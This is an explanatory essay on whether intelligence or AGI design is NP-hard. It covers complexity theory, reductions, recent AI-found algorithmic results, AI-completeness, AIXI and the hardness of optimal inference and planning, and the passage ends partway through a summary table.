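# Is intelligence NP-hard? Computational complexity, the building of minds and the evidence of evolution

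## What does it mean for a problem to be NP-hard?

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much time and memory a computation needs and how fast that need grows as the task gets larger. One of its central notions is NP-hardness. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Examples include planning the shortest delivery route and fitting a school's exams into a timetable. Some people have suggested that intelligence, or building an intelligent machine, is also NP-hard. Whether they are right depends on what the term means, and it implies less than most people expect.

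### Counting steps

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with blanks in it, and an instance is that question with the blanks filled in. In the travelling salesman problem, the blanks are a list of cities and the distances between them, and the question is which round trip through all the cities is shortest. The capitals of the European Union and the distances between them make up one of infinitely many instances. An algorithm for a problem is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow to reach the right answer on every instance.

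The size of an instance is the number of symbols needed to write it down, though people often use a more convenient number that grows with it, such as the number of cities, n. An algorithm's running time is the number of elementary steps it takes. Running time can differ enormously between instances of the same size, so by convention theorists take the longest running time for each size, called the worst case, and ask how it grows with n.

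Growth is polynomial if the number of steps rises no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. It is exponential if adding one to n multiplies the number of steps by a fixed factor, as with 2ⁿ. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the two compare as follows.

| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
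| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | about 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | about 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | about 10³⁰¹ | about 10²⁸⁴ years |

Faster hardware hardly helps with the right-hand columns. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle instances about 32 times as large with the n² method, but only ten more cities with the 2ⁿ method.

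Theorists therefore call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, and intractable if none does. This distinction is crude, because an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is useless despite being polynomial, and one that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps is practical up to n = 100,000 despite being exponential. It has lasted because people seldom devise algorithms with running times like these.

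### Finding and checking

The class P contains every yes/no problem that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour, becomes a yes/no problem if we set a limit and ask whether there is a round trip of, for example, at most 5,000 kilometres.

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for that question. But if the answer is yes, anyone given the tour can easily check it by adding up the distances. NP is the class of yes/no problems for which every yes answer has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The name is short for "nondeterministic polynomial", after an imaginary machine that guesses the evidence, and does not mean "not polynomial". Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that can solve the problem in polynomial time doesn't need the evidence.

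The standard example of a problem in NP is satisfiability, or SAT. An instance is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes the whole formula true. In the version that theorists use most, 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses, each clause offers three options joined by "or", and every clause must hold. For example:

(a or b or c) and (not-a or b or not-c) and (not-a or not-b or c)

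It is easy to check that setting a false, b true and c false satisfies all three clauses. Finding such a setting is harder when there are hundreds of variables, because n variables allow 2ⁿ settings.

Whether P equals NP is the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them.

### How hardness passes from one problem to another

A polynomial-time reduction from problem A to problem B converts any instance of A into an instance of B that has the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A, because we can convert an instance of A and run B's algorithm on the result. So B is at least as hard as A, up to a polynomial.

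In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, Lance Fortnow gives an example of the problem of finding cliques. Given the whole friendship network of Facebook, the task is to find 300 users who are all friends with one another. 3-SAT reduces to the clique problem, even though finding cliques seems to have nothing to do with logic. The three-clause formula above is enough to show how the reduction works.

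We draw one point for every option in every clause, which makes nine points, and join two points with a line if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other. For example, the a in the first clause has a line to the b in the second, but none to the not-a, which contradicts it. Of the 27 pairs from different clauses, six are contradictory, so the drawing has 21 lines. We then use the clique algorithm to check whether the drawing contains three points that are all joined to one another.

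If some setting satisfies the formula, the drawing contains a clique of three points. Such a setting makes at least one option true in each clause, here b in the first and not-a in the other two. The points for these options come from different clauses, and two true options cannot contradict each other, so a line joins every pair. Conversely, any three mutually joined points must come from different clauses, because no line joins two points in the same clause. None of the three contradicts another, so one setting can make them all true and satisfy every clause. A formula with m clauses gives 3m points and a search for a clique of size m, and a computer can make the drawing in roughly m² steps. Anyone who could find cliques fast could therefore solve 3-SAT fast.

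Such translations matter because every problem in NP reduces to SAT, a theorem that Stephen Cook published in 1971 and Leonid Levin found independently. The proof uses the fact that checking evidence is a computation, which a formula can describe. The formula has a variable for the content of each memory cell at each moment, and clauses that encode the rules of the machine. It can be satisfied exactly when some piece of evidence would pass the check.

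A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. SAT is NP-hard by Cook's theorem, and since SAT reduces to 3-SAT and 3-SAT to clique, clique is NP-hard too. A longer chain of reductions shows the same for the travelling salesman problem. Problems that are both NP-hard and in NP are called NP-complete, and Fortnow counts tens of thousands of them. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would put all of NP in P.

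To show that a new problem is hard, one must translate a known hard problem into it. People often do the reverse, but translating the new problem into SAT shows only that it is no harder than SAT, which is also true of easy problems such as sorting a list.

### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness compares the difficulty of problems and does not specify a running time. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard problem, but an algorithm might still solve one in less than exponential time. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger claim, the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2 to the power cn steps for some fixed c above zero. Researchers relied on it for decades, until AI systems refuted it in October 2026. OpenAI's algorithm, which Fortnow describes in Computational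 Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), has a running time whose exponent is roughly n·log log n / √(log n), which grows a little more slowly than n. Anthropic published a similar result in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which one of its internal models had found without human input. 3-SAT is still NP-hard. Fortnow points out that the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2ⁿ steps for n cities, because translating the problem into 3-SAT produces so many variables that the saving disappears.

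The definition also concerns only the worst case. An average-case claim is about the time typically needed to solve instances drawn from a stated distribution, and a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on average. For example, a random 3-SAT formula with many variables and few clauses almost always has a satisfying assignment that a simple procedure finds quickly. A claim that a problem is hard on average is meaningless unless it specifies the distribution.

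Another option is an approximation algorithm, which returns a solution that may not be the best but is guaranteed to lie within a stated distance of it. There is a simple one for the travelling salesman problem when a direct road is never longer than a detour. The algorithm first finds the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities, which is a tractable problem. It then traces a route around the network that uses each road twice, and skips any city already visited. The resulting tour is at most twice the length of the network. The best tour is at least as long as the network, because removing one leg from it leaves a set of roads that still connects all the cities. The algorithm's tour is therefore at most twice as long as the best one. For some other NP-hard problems, even finding a rough approximation is NP-hard.

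A heuristic is a method that often works well but isn't guaranteed to. For example, always driving to the nearest unvisited city usually gives a decent tour, but on some maps it gives a terrible one. Heuristics have changed how practitioners see the subject. In *AI and Intro Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2025), Fortnow recalls that students used to learn that a proof of NP-completeness was a reason to give up. He says it is now a reason to try other approaches, since software handles many practical instances of SAT and the travelling salesman problem.

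All of this depends on the difference between a problem and an instance, which is where arguments about intelligence most easily go wrong. A problem is an infinite family of instances, and NP-hardness is a property of the whole family. No single instance can be NP-hard, because some trivial program prints the right answer to it, even if nobody knows which program that is.

A hard family of problems can also contain easy parts. One part of SAT, called 2-SAT, consists of the formulas whose clauses have only two options, and it is easy. A clause "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, and if b is false, a must be true. An algorithm can follow chains of these implications from each variable. The formula has no satisfying setting exactly when, for some variable, assuming it true forces it to be false and assuming it false forces it to be true. The check takes time proportional to the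 length of the formula. So a person with a million SAT instances to solve, who knows only that SAT is NP-hard, does not yet know whether those instances are hard, because they may have a structure that makes them easy, as 2-SAT formulas do.

A positive result about an infinite family of instances can also be no help with the ones we need to solve. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien reports in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that the version of OpenAI's new SAT algorithm that attains the main bound just tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has around 2²⁶⁶ atoms. So the theorem overturned a central assumption of the field but makes no difference for any formula that a computer could ever store.

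### Where P versus NP stands

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved whether P equals NP, so every statement of the form "this problem is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists" still assumes that P ≠ NP.

Most computer scientists accept the premise that P ≠ NP. Gasarch gave two reasons for it in a text that he wrote about two years ago and published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for a fast SAT algorithm and failed, and such an algorithm would also give fast algorithms for everything in NP, which he finds the more telling point. He published the text because three other hardness conjectures, which he had believed only for the first kind of reason, had just been refuted. One was the exponential time hypothesis. Another held that no algorithm can decide in substantially fewer than n² steps whether three numbers on a list of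 n add up to zero, and an Anthropic system brought the exponent down to 1.9992. Decades of failed attempts are evidently weaker evidence than they used to seem. The second reason still stands, though it is not a proof.

Opinions on how near a proof might be have diverged. In June, in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), Fortnow wrote that there was not "even a viable approach". A proof would have to rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, including ones that don't resemble a search, and researchers know no general way to handle such algorithms except to simulate them, which provably does not suffice. One commenter replied that ruling out infinitely many algorithms is not hopeless in itself, since there is a simple proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt. That is fair, but so is another commenter's answer that it is much easier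 to show that no algorithm ever succeeds than to show that none succeeds quickly.

Five months later, on 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s. Many had regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP itself. It concerns the permanent, a particular sum of products of the entries in an n-by-n table of numbers. The proofs show that no scheme of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a polynomial number of operations. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the year's most important result in the field so far. He explained that it does not carry over to P ≠ NP because schemes restricted to adding and multiplying may be much weaker than ordinary programs, and the proof supplies no technique for dealing with ordinary programs. The computer scientist Scott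 Aaronson drew a different lesson from the same week, writing that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far" (quoted in Basu and Sabin, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, 2026). In a post of 3 December, Fortnow maintained that he will not see one in his lifetime.

Whether P equals NP matters less in practice than the problem's fame suggests. Fortnow points out in the same post that P could equal NP even if the algorithm were too slow to use, and that SAT software and neural networks could keep solving the cases people care about even if P ≠ NP.

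People have asked whether intelligence is NP-hard partly because much of what intelligent beings do resembles known NP-hard problems. The blog post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives the examples of packing a suitcase, scheduling a meeting and seating wedding guests, and concludes that even superhuman intelligences will struggle with such tasks. The post assumes that NP-hard problems require exponential time, which the definition does not say, and grants that good-enough answers are often easy to find. The question also applies to building a mind. The number of possible computer programs grows exponentially with their length, very few of them are intelligent, and searching for one that is looks at first sight like searching for values that satisfy a very long formula. But human minds exist, and natural selection produced them without understanding the problem.

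## What could it mean to say that intelligence is NP-hard?

Taken literally, the claim that intelligence is NP-hard is neither true nor false. NP-hardness is a property of problems with infinitely many instances. A human-level mind is one finite thing, and building one is a single instance, so neither can be NP-hard. For the claim to mean anything, its supporters have to say what the instances are and what grows from one instance to the next.

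Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, makes a similar point about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to tell whether it is a person or a program. Aaronson allows 10²⁰ bits for the whole conversation, which is generous because people make up their minds about each other quickly. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length and, beside each one, what a particular person would type next. A program that looked up its replies in this table would pass the test. The table would be far too large for the observable universe, but it is finite, so passing the test is computable. Anyone who believes that no program could ever pass has to argue that every program capable of passing would need too much of some resource, such as time or memory.

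Aaronson also writes that such a sceptic needs to claim that the computational resources required to pass a test of length n grow exponentially with n, so that no program does much better than the table. He sees no compelling evidence for this claim, and thinks that a proof would be out of reach even if it were true. In a footnote he credits Gil Kalai with an alternative, which is that perhaps an efficient program for passing the test exists but takes exponential resources to find. A computer could then simulate a human brain efficiently, though maybe only with a program that no human could ever write.

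### Performing, finding and improving

Kalai's suggestion separates the computation needed to run a mind from the computation needed to obtain one. It is also useful to treat obtaining a better mind as a third problem.

The performing problem is how hard a mind's tasks become as they grow, for example when a conversation gets longer or a delivery route has more stops. The finding problem is how hard it is to find an intelligent program, whether by design, learning or evolution. The improving problem is how quickly the difficulty of finding a better mind rises with the level of intelligence sought.

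A mind may take little computation to run but a great deal to find, just as a lock is easy to open with the key but hard to pick. If brains are a kind of computer, their existence proves that a machine of modest size can do what people do in real time, but we can't infer from this how long a search for such a machine would take.

Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003), in *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, prove that designing a simple kind of agent can be hard even when running it is easy. Their simplest agents are lists with one action for each state of the environment, so running an agent means looking up one entry per step. The design problem is to decide, given a description of an environment and some goal states, whether any such list takes the agent to a goal. This problem is NP-complete when the environment is deterministic.

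The problem is in NP because a designer can show that a list works by following the single run it produces. It is NP-hard because any SAT formula can be turned into a corridor with one room for each variable. Every room has a door marked "true" and a door marked "false". Both lead to the next room, but the building records the agent's choices, and after the last room the agent gets a prize if those choices satisfy the formula. If the formula holds when a is false, b is true and c is false, then the list "false, true, false" wins the prize. A formula with 300 variables needs a list of only 300 actions, which takes 300 steps to run, but a fast general method for designing such lists would also solve SAT quickly.

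Laurence and colleagues cite earlier results showing that designing an agent with perfect recall is tractable when the effect of an action depends only on the current state. Stewart (2003), in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, analyzed how hard a set of such design problems is in terms of the number of states and actions. Some were in P and some were NP-complete. Others were as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which most theorists believe makes them harder than NP-complete problems. So even for toy agents, the difficulty of design depends on which environments the designer has to handle.

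The reverse case, a program that is easy to write but hard to run, is more familiar. A first-year student could write a few lines of code that solve SAT by trying every setting of the variables, but running them on n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, is more extreme, since its definition is short but no computer can run it.

Finding an intelligent program and improving it can also differ in difficulty. For the travelling salesman problem, a decent tour can be easy to find even though the best one is not. Minds could be similar, with decent ones easy to find and very good ones infeasible. Or the first intelligent program could take a great deal of computation to find, and better versions might then take little.

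### The finding problem, stated exactly

An instance of the finding problem consists of a size limit k, a time limit t, a way of scoring behaviour and a threshold. The task is to find a program of at most k bits that runs within time t and scores above the threshold. The score could come from a set of exam questions, or from an average over many environments, as in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence.

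In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Squark, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, treats building artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a search of this type and conjectures that the search takes time exponential in the length of the program. Squark states that the conjecture applies only to the search, since a program must run efficiently to count as an AGI.

The finding problem resembles an NP problem as long as scores are quick to compute. The program is its own evidence, because anyone can run it on the tests and add up the marks. For this check to count as polynomial-time, the time limit t has to contribute to the size of the instance, so theorists write it as a row of t ones. A more serious condition is that quick tests must exist. A hundred logic puzzles are quick to mark, but it takes years to find out how well a program runs a company. Aaronson similarly points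 out that composing great poetry is an NP-type problem only if some fast algorithm can recognise great poetry.

The obvious way to solve the problem is to try every candidate. There are 2ᵏ strings of exactly k bits and almost as many shorter ones, so an exhaustive search has to test about 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates for up to t steps on every question. This is the crudest method, and a much faster one might exist.

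One precise version of the problem has been proved NP-hard. Given a list of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, together with a time limit and a size limit, the problem is to decide whether some program within the limits gives every input its correct label. Ko asked in 1990 whether this is NP-hard, and showed that the usual style of proof in complexity theory could not establish it. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is, using randomized reductions. The proof also shows that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where a program within the limits labels every input correctly from cases where even somewhat larger programs, however slow, do hardly better than guessing.

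A score threshold fits intelligence better than requiring perfection. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2026) study a version of the problem in which the program only has to be right on most examples. They prove that estimating the length of the shortest such program is NP-hard, even if the estimate may be off by a certain factor. This estimation problem is also hard on average, for some distribution of instances that a computer can generate quickly, exactly when some problem in NP is hard on average in this sense. If the estimate may be slightly less accurate, the problem is hard on average exactly when one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them.

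In Hirahara's construction, the hard part is deciding whether a short program fits all the examples. Finding some program that fits them is easy with the standard method for solving linear equations, so the result doesn't show that finding an intelligent program is NP-hard. A commenter on Squark's post objected that builders of AI want "any solution, not the shortest solution". This is a good objection, but the size limit still matters, because a program with unlimited room could memorise the answers to the tests and fail on everything else. A looser limit also doesn't make every case easy. Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that secure ciphers would produce examples that no fast learner can learn to predict, whatever form its answer takes.

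But ciphers are designed to prevent prediction, and nothing suggests that ordinary experience resembles their output. The theorems cover every possible list of examples, including the most contrived, while a mind only needs to handle the examples it meets in its world. Those could form an easy special case of a hard problem, as 2-SAT does within SAT. The hardness results don't establish how difficult the finding problem is for worlds like ours, which is what matters for intelligence.

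### What has to grow, and what human-level fixes

A claim about growth rates needs some quantity that can increase without limit. For the performing problem, this is the complexity of the situations, measured for example by the length of a conversation. Conversation length is not an entirely natural choice, because the Turing test compares a program with human beings, and Aaronson doubts that the test makes sense for conversations longer than any human could hold. For the finding problem, the natural choice is the size limit k, and for the improving problem it is the score. The score must have no maximum, so a score out of 100 would not work.

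If the goal is a human-level mind, the threshold no longer grows. Assuming that a program can match a brain at all, some fixed program size is enough, and exhaustive search takes a fixed number of steps. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, so it has nothing to classify here. The search could still be impractical, since the fixed number might be 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and Aaronson notes that the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before a computer can go through that many candidates.

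Exponential growth doesn't necessarily make a problem impractical to solve either. Suppose that the number of candidates to test doubles with each additional bit of design. If a human-level mind takes 40 bits beyond what the designers already know, a machine that tests a billion candidates a second finishes in 18 minutes. If it takes 400 bits, the machine has to test about 10¹²⁰ candidates and would never finish in practice. The growth rate is the same in both cases, so feasibility depends on how many more bits a human-level mind requires. Complexity theorists usually ignore constants of this kind because they vary with the details of the machine and the starting point.

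Squark conceded this when commenters raised it, replying that AGI design might take exponential time in general and that human-level AGI might still be feasible with the resources we have. The concession removes most of the argument's force against human-level machines, unless someone can estimate the constants. It does not affect the improving problem, which is the subject of Squark's more careful statement of the conjecture: the resources needed to produce an agent grow very fast with the intelligence we demand of it.

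### AI-complete problems

Some researchers have tried to give AI its own version of NP-completeness. Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s, and by 1991 the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, applied it to problems that can't be solved without a human-level machine. Its examples were matching humans at vision and at understanding language.

Yampolskiy defines the slang terms in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. He imagines a Human Oracle, a function that can compute whatever any human mind can compute. An AI problem is one the Human Oracle can solve. It is AI-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm can convert every other AI problem into it. An AI-hard problem is at least as hard as the AI-complete ones, but humans need not be able to solve it.

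Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test. Any question that some human can answer can be asked during the test, and a machine that can always reply like a human will answer it. He then argues that a machine that answers questions at a human level could pass the test, and that a machine that understands speech could answer written questions, because software can read them aloud to it. Chess does not qualify, because a position on a chessboard can encode very little information.

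The analogy with NP lacks most of what makes NP-completeness informative. Cook's theorem is surprising because logical formulas don't seem able to express every problem with checkable answers, and Cook had to construct the translation. No such translation is needed for the Turing test, which already includes every AI problem because the judge may ask anything. The Human Oracle also contains a finite number of minds, none of which can read a question of unlimited length. When questions have bounded length, a lookup table can give every answer immediately, so requiring conversions to take polynomial time rules nothing out.

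More importantly, calling a problem AI-complete implies nothing about how much computation it takes. NP is defined in terms of running time, whereas Yampolskiy's definitions would still hold if a fast program solved every AI-complete problem tomorrow. They concern which human abilities, once mechanised, would let us mechanise the others. That is reasonable to ask, but the definitions aren't evidence that any of these abilities is hard to mechanise.

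The finding problem falls outside his scheme, as his treatment of programming shows. He classes programming as AI-hard but does not call it AI-complete, because one possible assignment is to write a program that passes the Turing test, and he did not know whether humans could do that.

Other formal versions rely on people too. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, included a human in the model of computation to classify problems by how the work is divided between human and machine. In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who wanted puzzles to keep automated programs off websites, called a problem hard if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution is difficult to find. This definition explicitly relies on expert opinion. According to LessWrong's *AI-complete*, people still mostly use the term to convey a qualitative sense of difficulty.

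### Sorting the sceptical arguments

Concepts from computer science are more useful for sorting arguments. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism in the Language of the Theory of Computation* (2026), Guerzhoy sorts the reasons people give for doubting that language models can reach human level into five categories, according to the limit each reason invokes. The last column of the table adds the problem each category bears on.

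| Category | Claim about human-level language | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No computer could produce it, however long it ran | Performing |
| Intractable | A computer could produce it, but only in an infeasible amount of time | Performing |
| Unlearnable | A fast program could produce it, but language models cannot learn to do so from a feasible amount of data | Finding |
| Not representable | Language models cannot express a program that produces it | Performing, for one type of machine |
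| Category error | Producing it is not a computation at all | None of the three |

The first category includes Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorems that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine following fixed rules can reach. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that thinking requires a solution to the frame problem, which is intractable in general, belongs to the second. The frame problem is roughly the problem of working out what an action leaves unchanged. Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy counts this as an argument that human-level language *may* be intractable. He distinguishes such claims from assertions of impossibility, which would need a proof.

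Guerzhoy's main finding is that many arguments that seem to be about what language models can do are actually about what they can learn. For instance, the AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that human-level language needs a model of how the world works, and that language models have none. But mathematical results suggest that a large enough neural network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the open question is whether training on text would produce a model of the world. In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues set out to prove, with the Ingenia Theorem, that learning a human-like mind from data is intractable. Their argument is also about learning, and Guerzhoy disputes that the proof shows this.

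All five categories depend on the phrase "human-level", which Guerzhoy admits is difficult to formalise. His suggested criterion is that a machine use language that people, including experts, cannot tell from a human's in any context, and he expects some sceptics to reject even that. The scheme is also narrower than the debate about intelligence. Kalai's suggestion fits only loosely under "unlearnable", because it would apply to programmers and to evolution as much as to learning from data. The table has no row for the improving problem, since its arguments are about whether machines can reach the human level, not what it would take to go beyond it.

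## How hard is it to be optimally intelligent?

Theorists have tried to define the best possible mind and work out how much computation it would need. The most general definitions describe minds that no computer can run. Narrower ideals, such as perfect planning or perfect chess, are mostly intractable.

### Ideal prediction

Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. But *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, and its next value is 58. People choose 10 because the rule that gives it is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor.

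In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff turned this preference into a formula. He measured the simplicity of a rule by the length of a computer program that follows it, and gave every sequence x of bits the probability

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Each additional bit halves a program's weight. If the even numbers take a 20-bit program and the formula above takes a 50-bit one, the even numbers get 2³⁰ (about a billion) times the weight. To predict the next bit, we compare ξ for the sequence followed by a 1 with ξ for the sequence followed by a 0. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

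Solomonoff induction needs little data. Suppose a program can compute the probabilities of the source that generates the bits, and let K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the source μ, be the length of the shortest such program. The error on each bit is the difference between its predicted and true probability. By Solomonoff's theorem, given in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the expected sum of the squared errors over the whole infinite sequence is at most about 0.35 K(μ), plus a constant. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, this bound is roughly 350, ignoring the constant. On average, then, at most about 35,000 predictions in the whole sequence are wrong by more than ten percentage points.

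But the computation never ends. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and no algorithm can tell in general which ones do. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer, adding a program's weight to the total whenever its output begins with x. The total would rise towards ξ(x), but nobody could tell how close it was.

### Ideal action

An intelligent being has to act as well as predict. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and express it as a number:

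Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far. The sum runs over all computable environments μ, which respond to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, which by definition is at most 1. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) makes simple environments count for more. By this measure the chess computer Deep Blue is less intelligent than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because Deep Blue can only play chess.

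The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every program q that could be its environment, meaning every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has received. It then chooses the policy p, a plan for all contingencies, that maximises

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

where V(p, q) is the future reward that p would earn if q were the real environment. AIXI takes the first action of this policy, observes the result and repeats the whole calculation.

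AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff induction. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can even produce a series of provisional answers that eventually settles on AIXI's choice. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no such program can always recognise a tie. If we accept any action whose expected reward is within a small distance ε of the maximum, and adjust the definition of value slightly, a program can produce provisional answers that eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have.

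The theory ignores how much computation a task takes. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher that an eavesdropper can break by splitting a very large number into its prime factors. This would be easy for AIXI because a short program can do it by trying one factor after another, even though the program would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

### A version that a computer could run

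Hutter also designed a computable substitute, AIXItl, which uses only programs that are at most l bits long and take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first searches all proofs of a certain length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. At every decision it runs each remaining program for t steps and takes the action with the highest estimate. Hutter proves that this estimate is always at least as high as that of any single program that meets the limits and has a short enough proof that it never overestimates.

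There are roughly 2ˡ programs of up to l bits, so each decision takes on the order of t · 2ˡ steps. This is infeasible even for modest l. Three hundred bits can store only about 37 characters of text, but 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is 17 billion programs for every atom in the observable universe. If each program gets 1,000 steps, a supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second needs about 6 × 10⁶⁷ years for one decision. The initial search for proofs takes even more computation, because proofs are usually much longer than the programs they are about. Searching for proofs of 1,000 bits takes around 10³⁰⁷ steps.

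In the comments on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, someone wrote that AIXItl is provably smarter than the human brain at general problem solving. Squark replied that it only matches the brain after a slowdown by a factor of 2 to the power of the length, in bits, of a program that emulates one. Such a program must be far longer than 300 bits, so the factor would be far greater than 2^300. Another commenter dismissed AIXItl as brute-force search, which is the best method only for an agent that knows nothing in advance about the problems it will face.

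The second commenter's objection helps explain the enormous number. Each program that AIXItl runs takes only t steps per decision. The factor 2ˡ arises because AIXItl searches for a good program and starts the search again at every decision, so most of the computation goes into the finding problem, not the performing problem. Hutter expects that removing the factor without losing generality will "almost certainly be a very difficult task", but he does not prove it impossible.

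### Narrower ideals

Real minds face more specific tasks, and for several of these theorists have worked out exactly how hard it is to be perfect.

One such task is reasoning from evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each item. A doctor's network might connect smoking to bronchitis and lung cancer, and connect both diseases to coughing. Inference means calculating a probability from evidence, such as the probability that a smoker with a cough has cancer. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. Huggins explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2013) that it is NP-hard because a network can encode any SAT formula.

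The three-clause formula from the first section shows how this works:

(a or b or c) and (not-a or b or not-c) and (not-a or not-b or c)

We make a, b and c independent coin tosses. For each clause, we add an item that is true exactly when at least one of the clause's three options is true. Further items combine the clauses one at a time, which keeps every probability table small, and the last item is true when all the clauses are. Each of the three clauses rules out a different one of the eight settings, so the last item is true with probability 5/8. For any formula, this probability is zero exactly when no setting satisfies it, so an algorithm for exact inference could solve SAT. It could even count the satisfying settings, which most theorists believe is much harder than finding out whether there are any. Inference is easy in some networks, including those shaped like a tree, but in the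 worst case even estimating a probability to within a fixed margin is NP-hard.

Another task is planning when actions have uncertain results, such as getting a robot across a warehouse whose slippery floor sometimes sends it the wrong way. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that the difficulty of such planning depends on how much the agent can see.

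If the robot always knows where it is, the problem is tractable, because a planner can start from the last step, work out the best action for each location, and go backwards one step at a time. If the robot has no sensors at all, its plan is a fixed list of actions, and finding the best list is NP-complete. The problem is hardest when the robot has poor sensors and has to infer its location from everything it has seen. Its plan has to cover every possible series of observations, and with two possible observations per step, there are about 10¹⁵ series of 50 steps. This version is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with polynomial memory.

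Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also show that the robot with poor sensors would probably be unable to carry out the best plan with a polynomial amount of time and memory, even if its designers had unlimited time to prepare. The performing problem is therefore hard here, unlike in the previous section's corridor of doors, where the agent was hard to design but easy to run.

These results assume that the plan has a limited number of steps. Without a limit, planning with partial observation is undecidable, as Leike and Hutter note, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. This happens even in a single world that Rote constructed, which has only six states, each with its own payoff. In planning terms, an agent without sensors starts in one of these states, and we know only the probability of each. No algorithm can decide, for all starting probabilities, whether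 some list of actions reaches a given average payoff.

Board games are a third example. Real boards have a fixed size, so theorists study versions of the games on n-by-n boards. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding whether White can force a win from a given chess position is EXPTIME-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. Two years later J. M. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules. These results are firmer than the NP-hardness results because EXPTIME-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP.

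| Task | What "optimal" means | Complexity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting in any computable environment | Highest expected reward, with simple environments weighted more | Uncomputable | Leike and Hutter |
| Inference in a Bayesian network | The exact probability | NP-hard | Cooper |
| Planning, everything visible | Highest expected reward | Polynomial time | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
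| Planning, nothing visible, limited steps | Highest expected reward | NP-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
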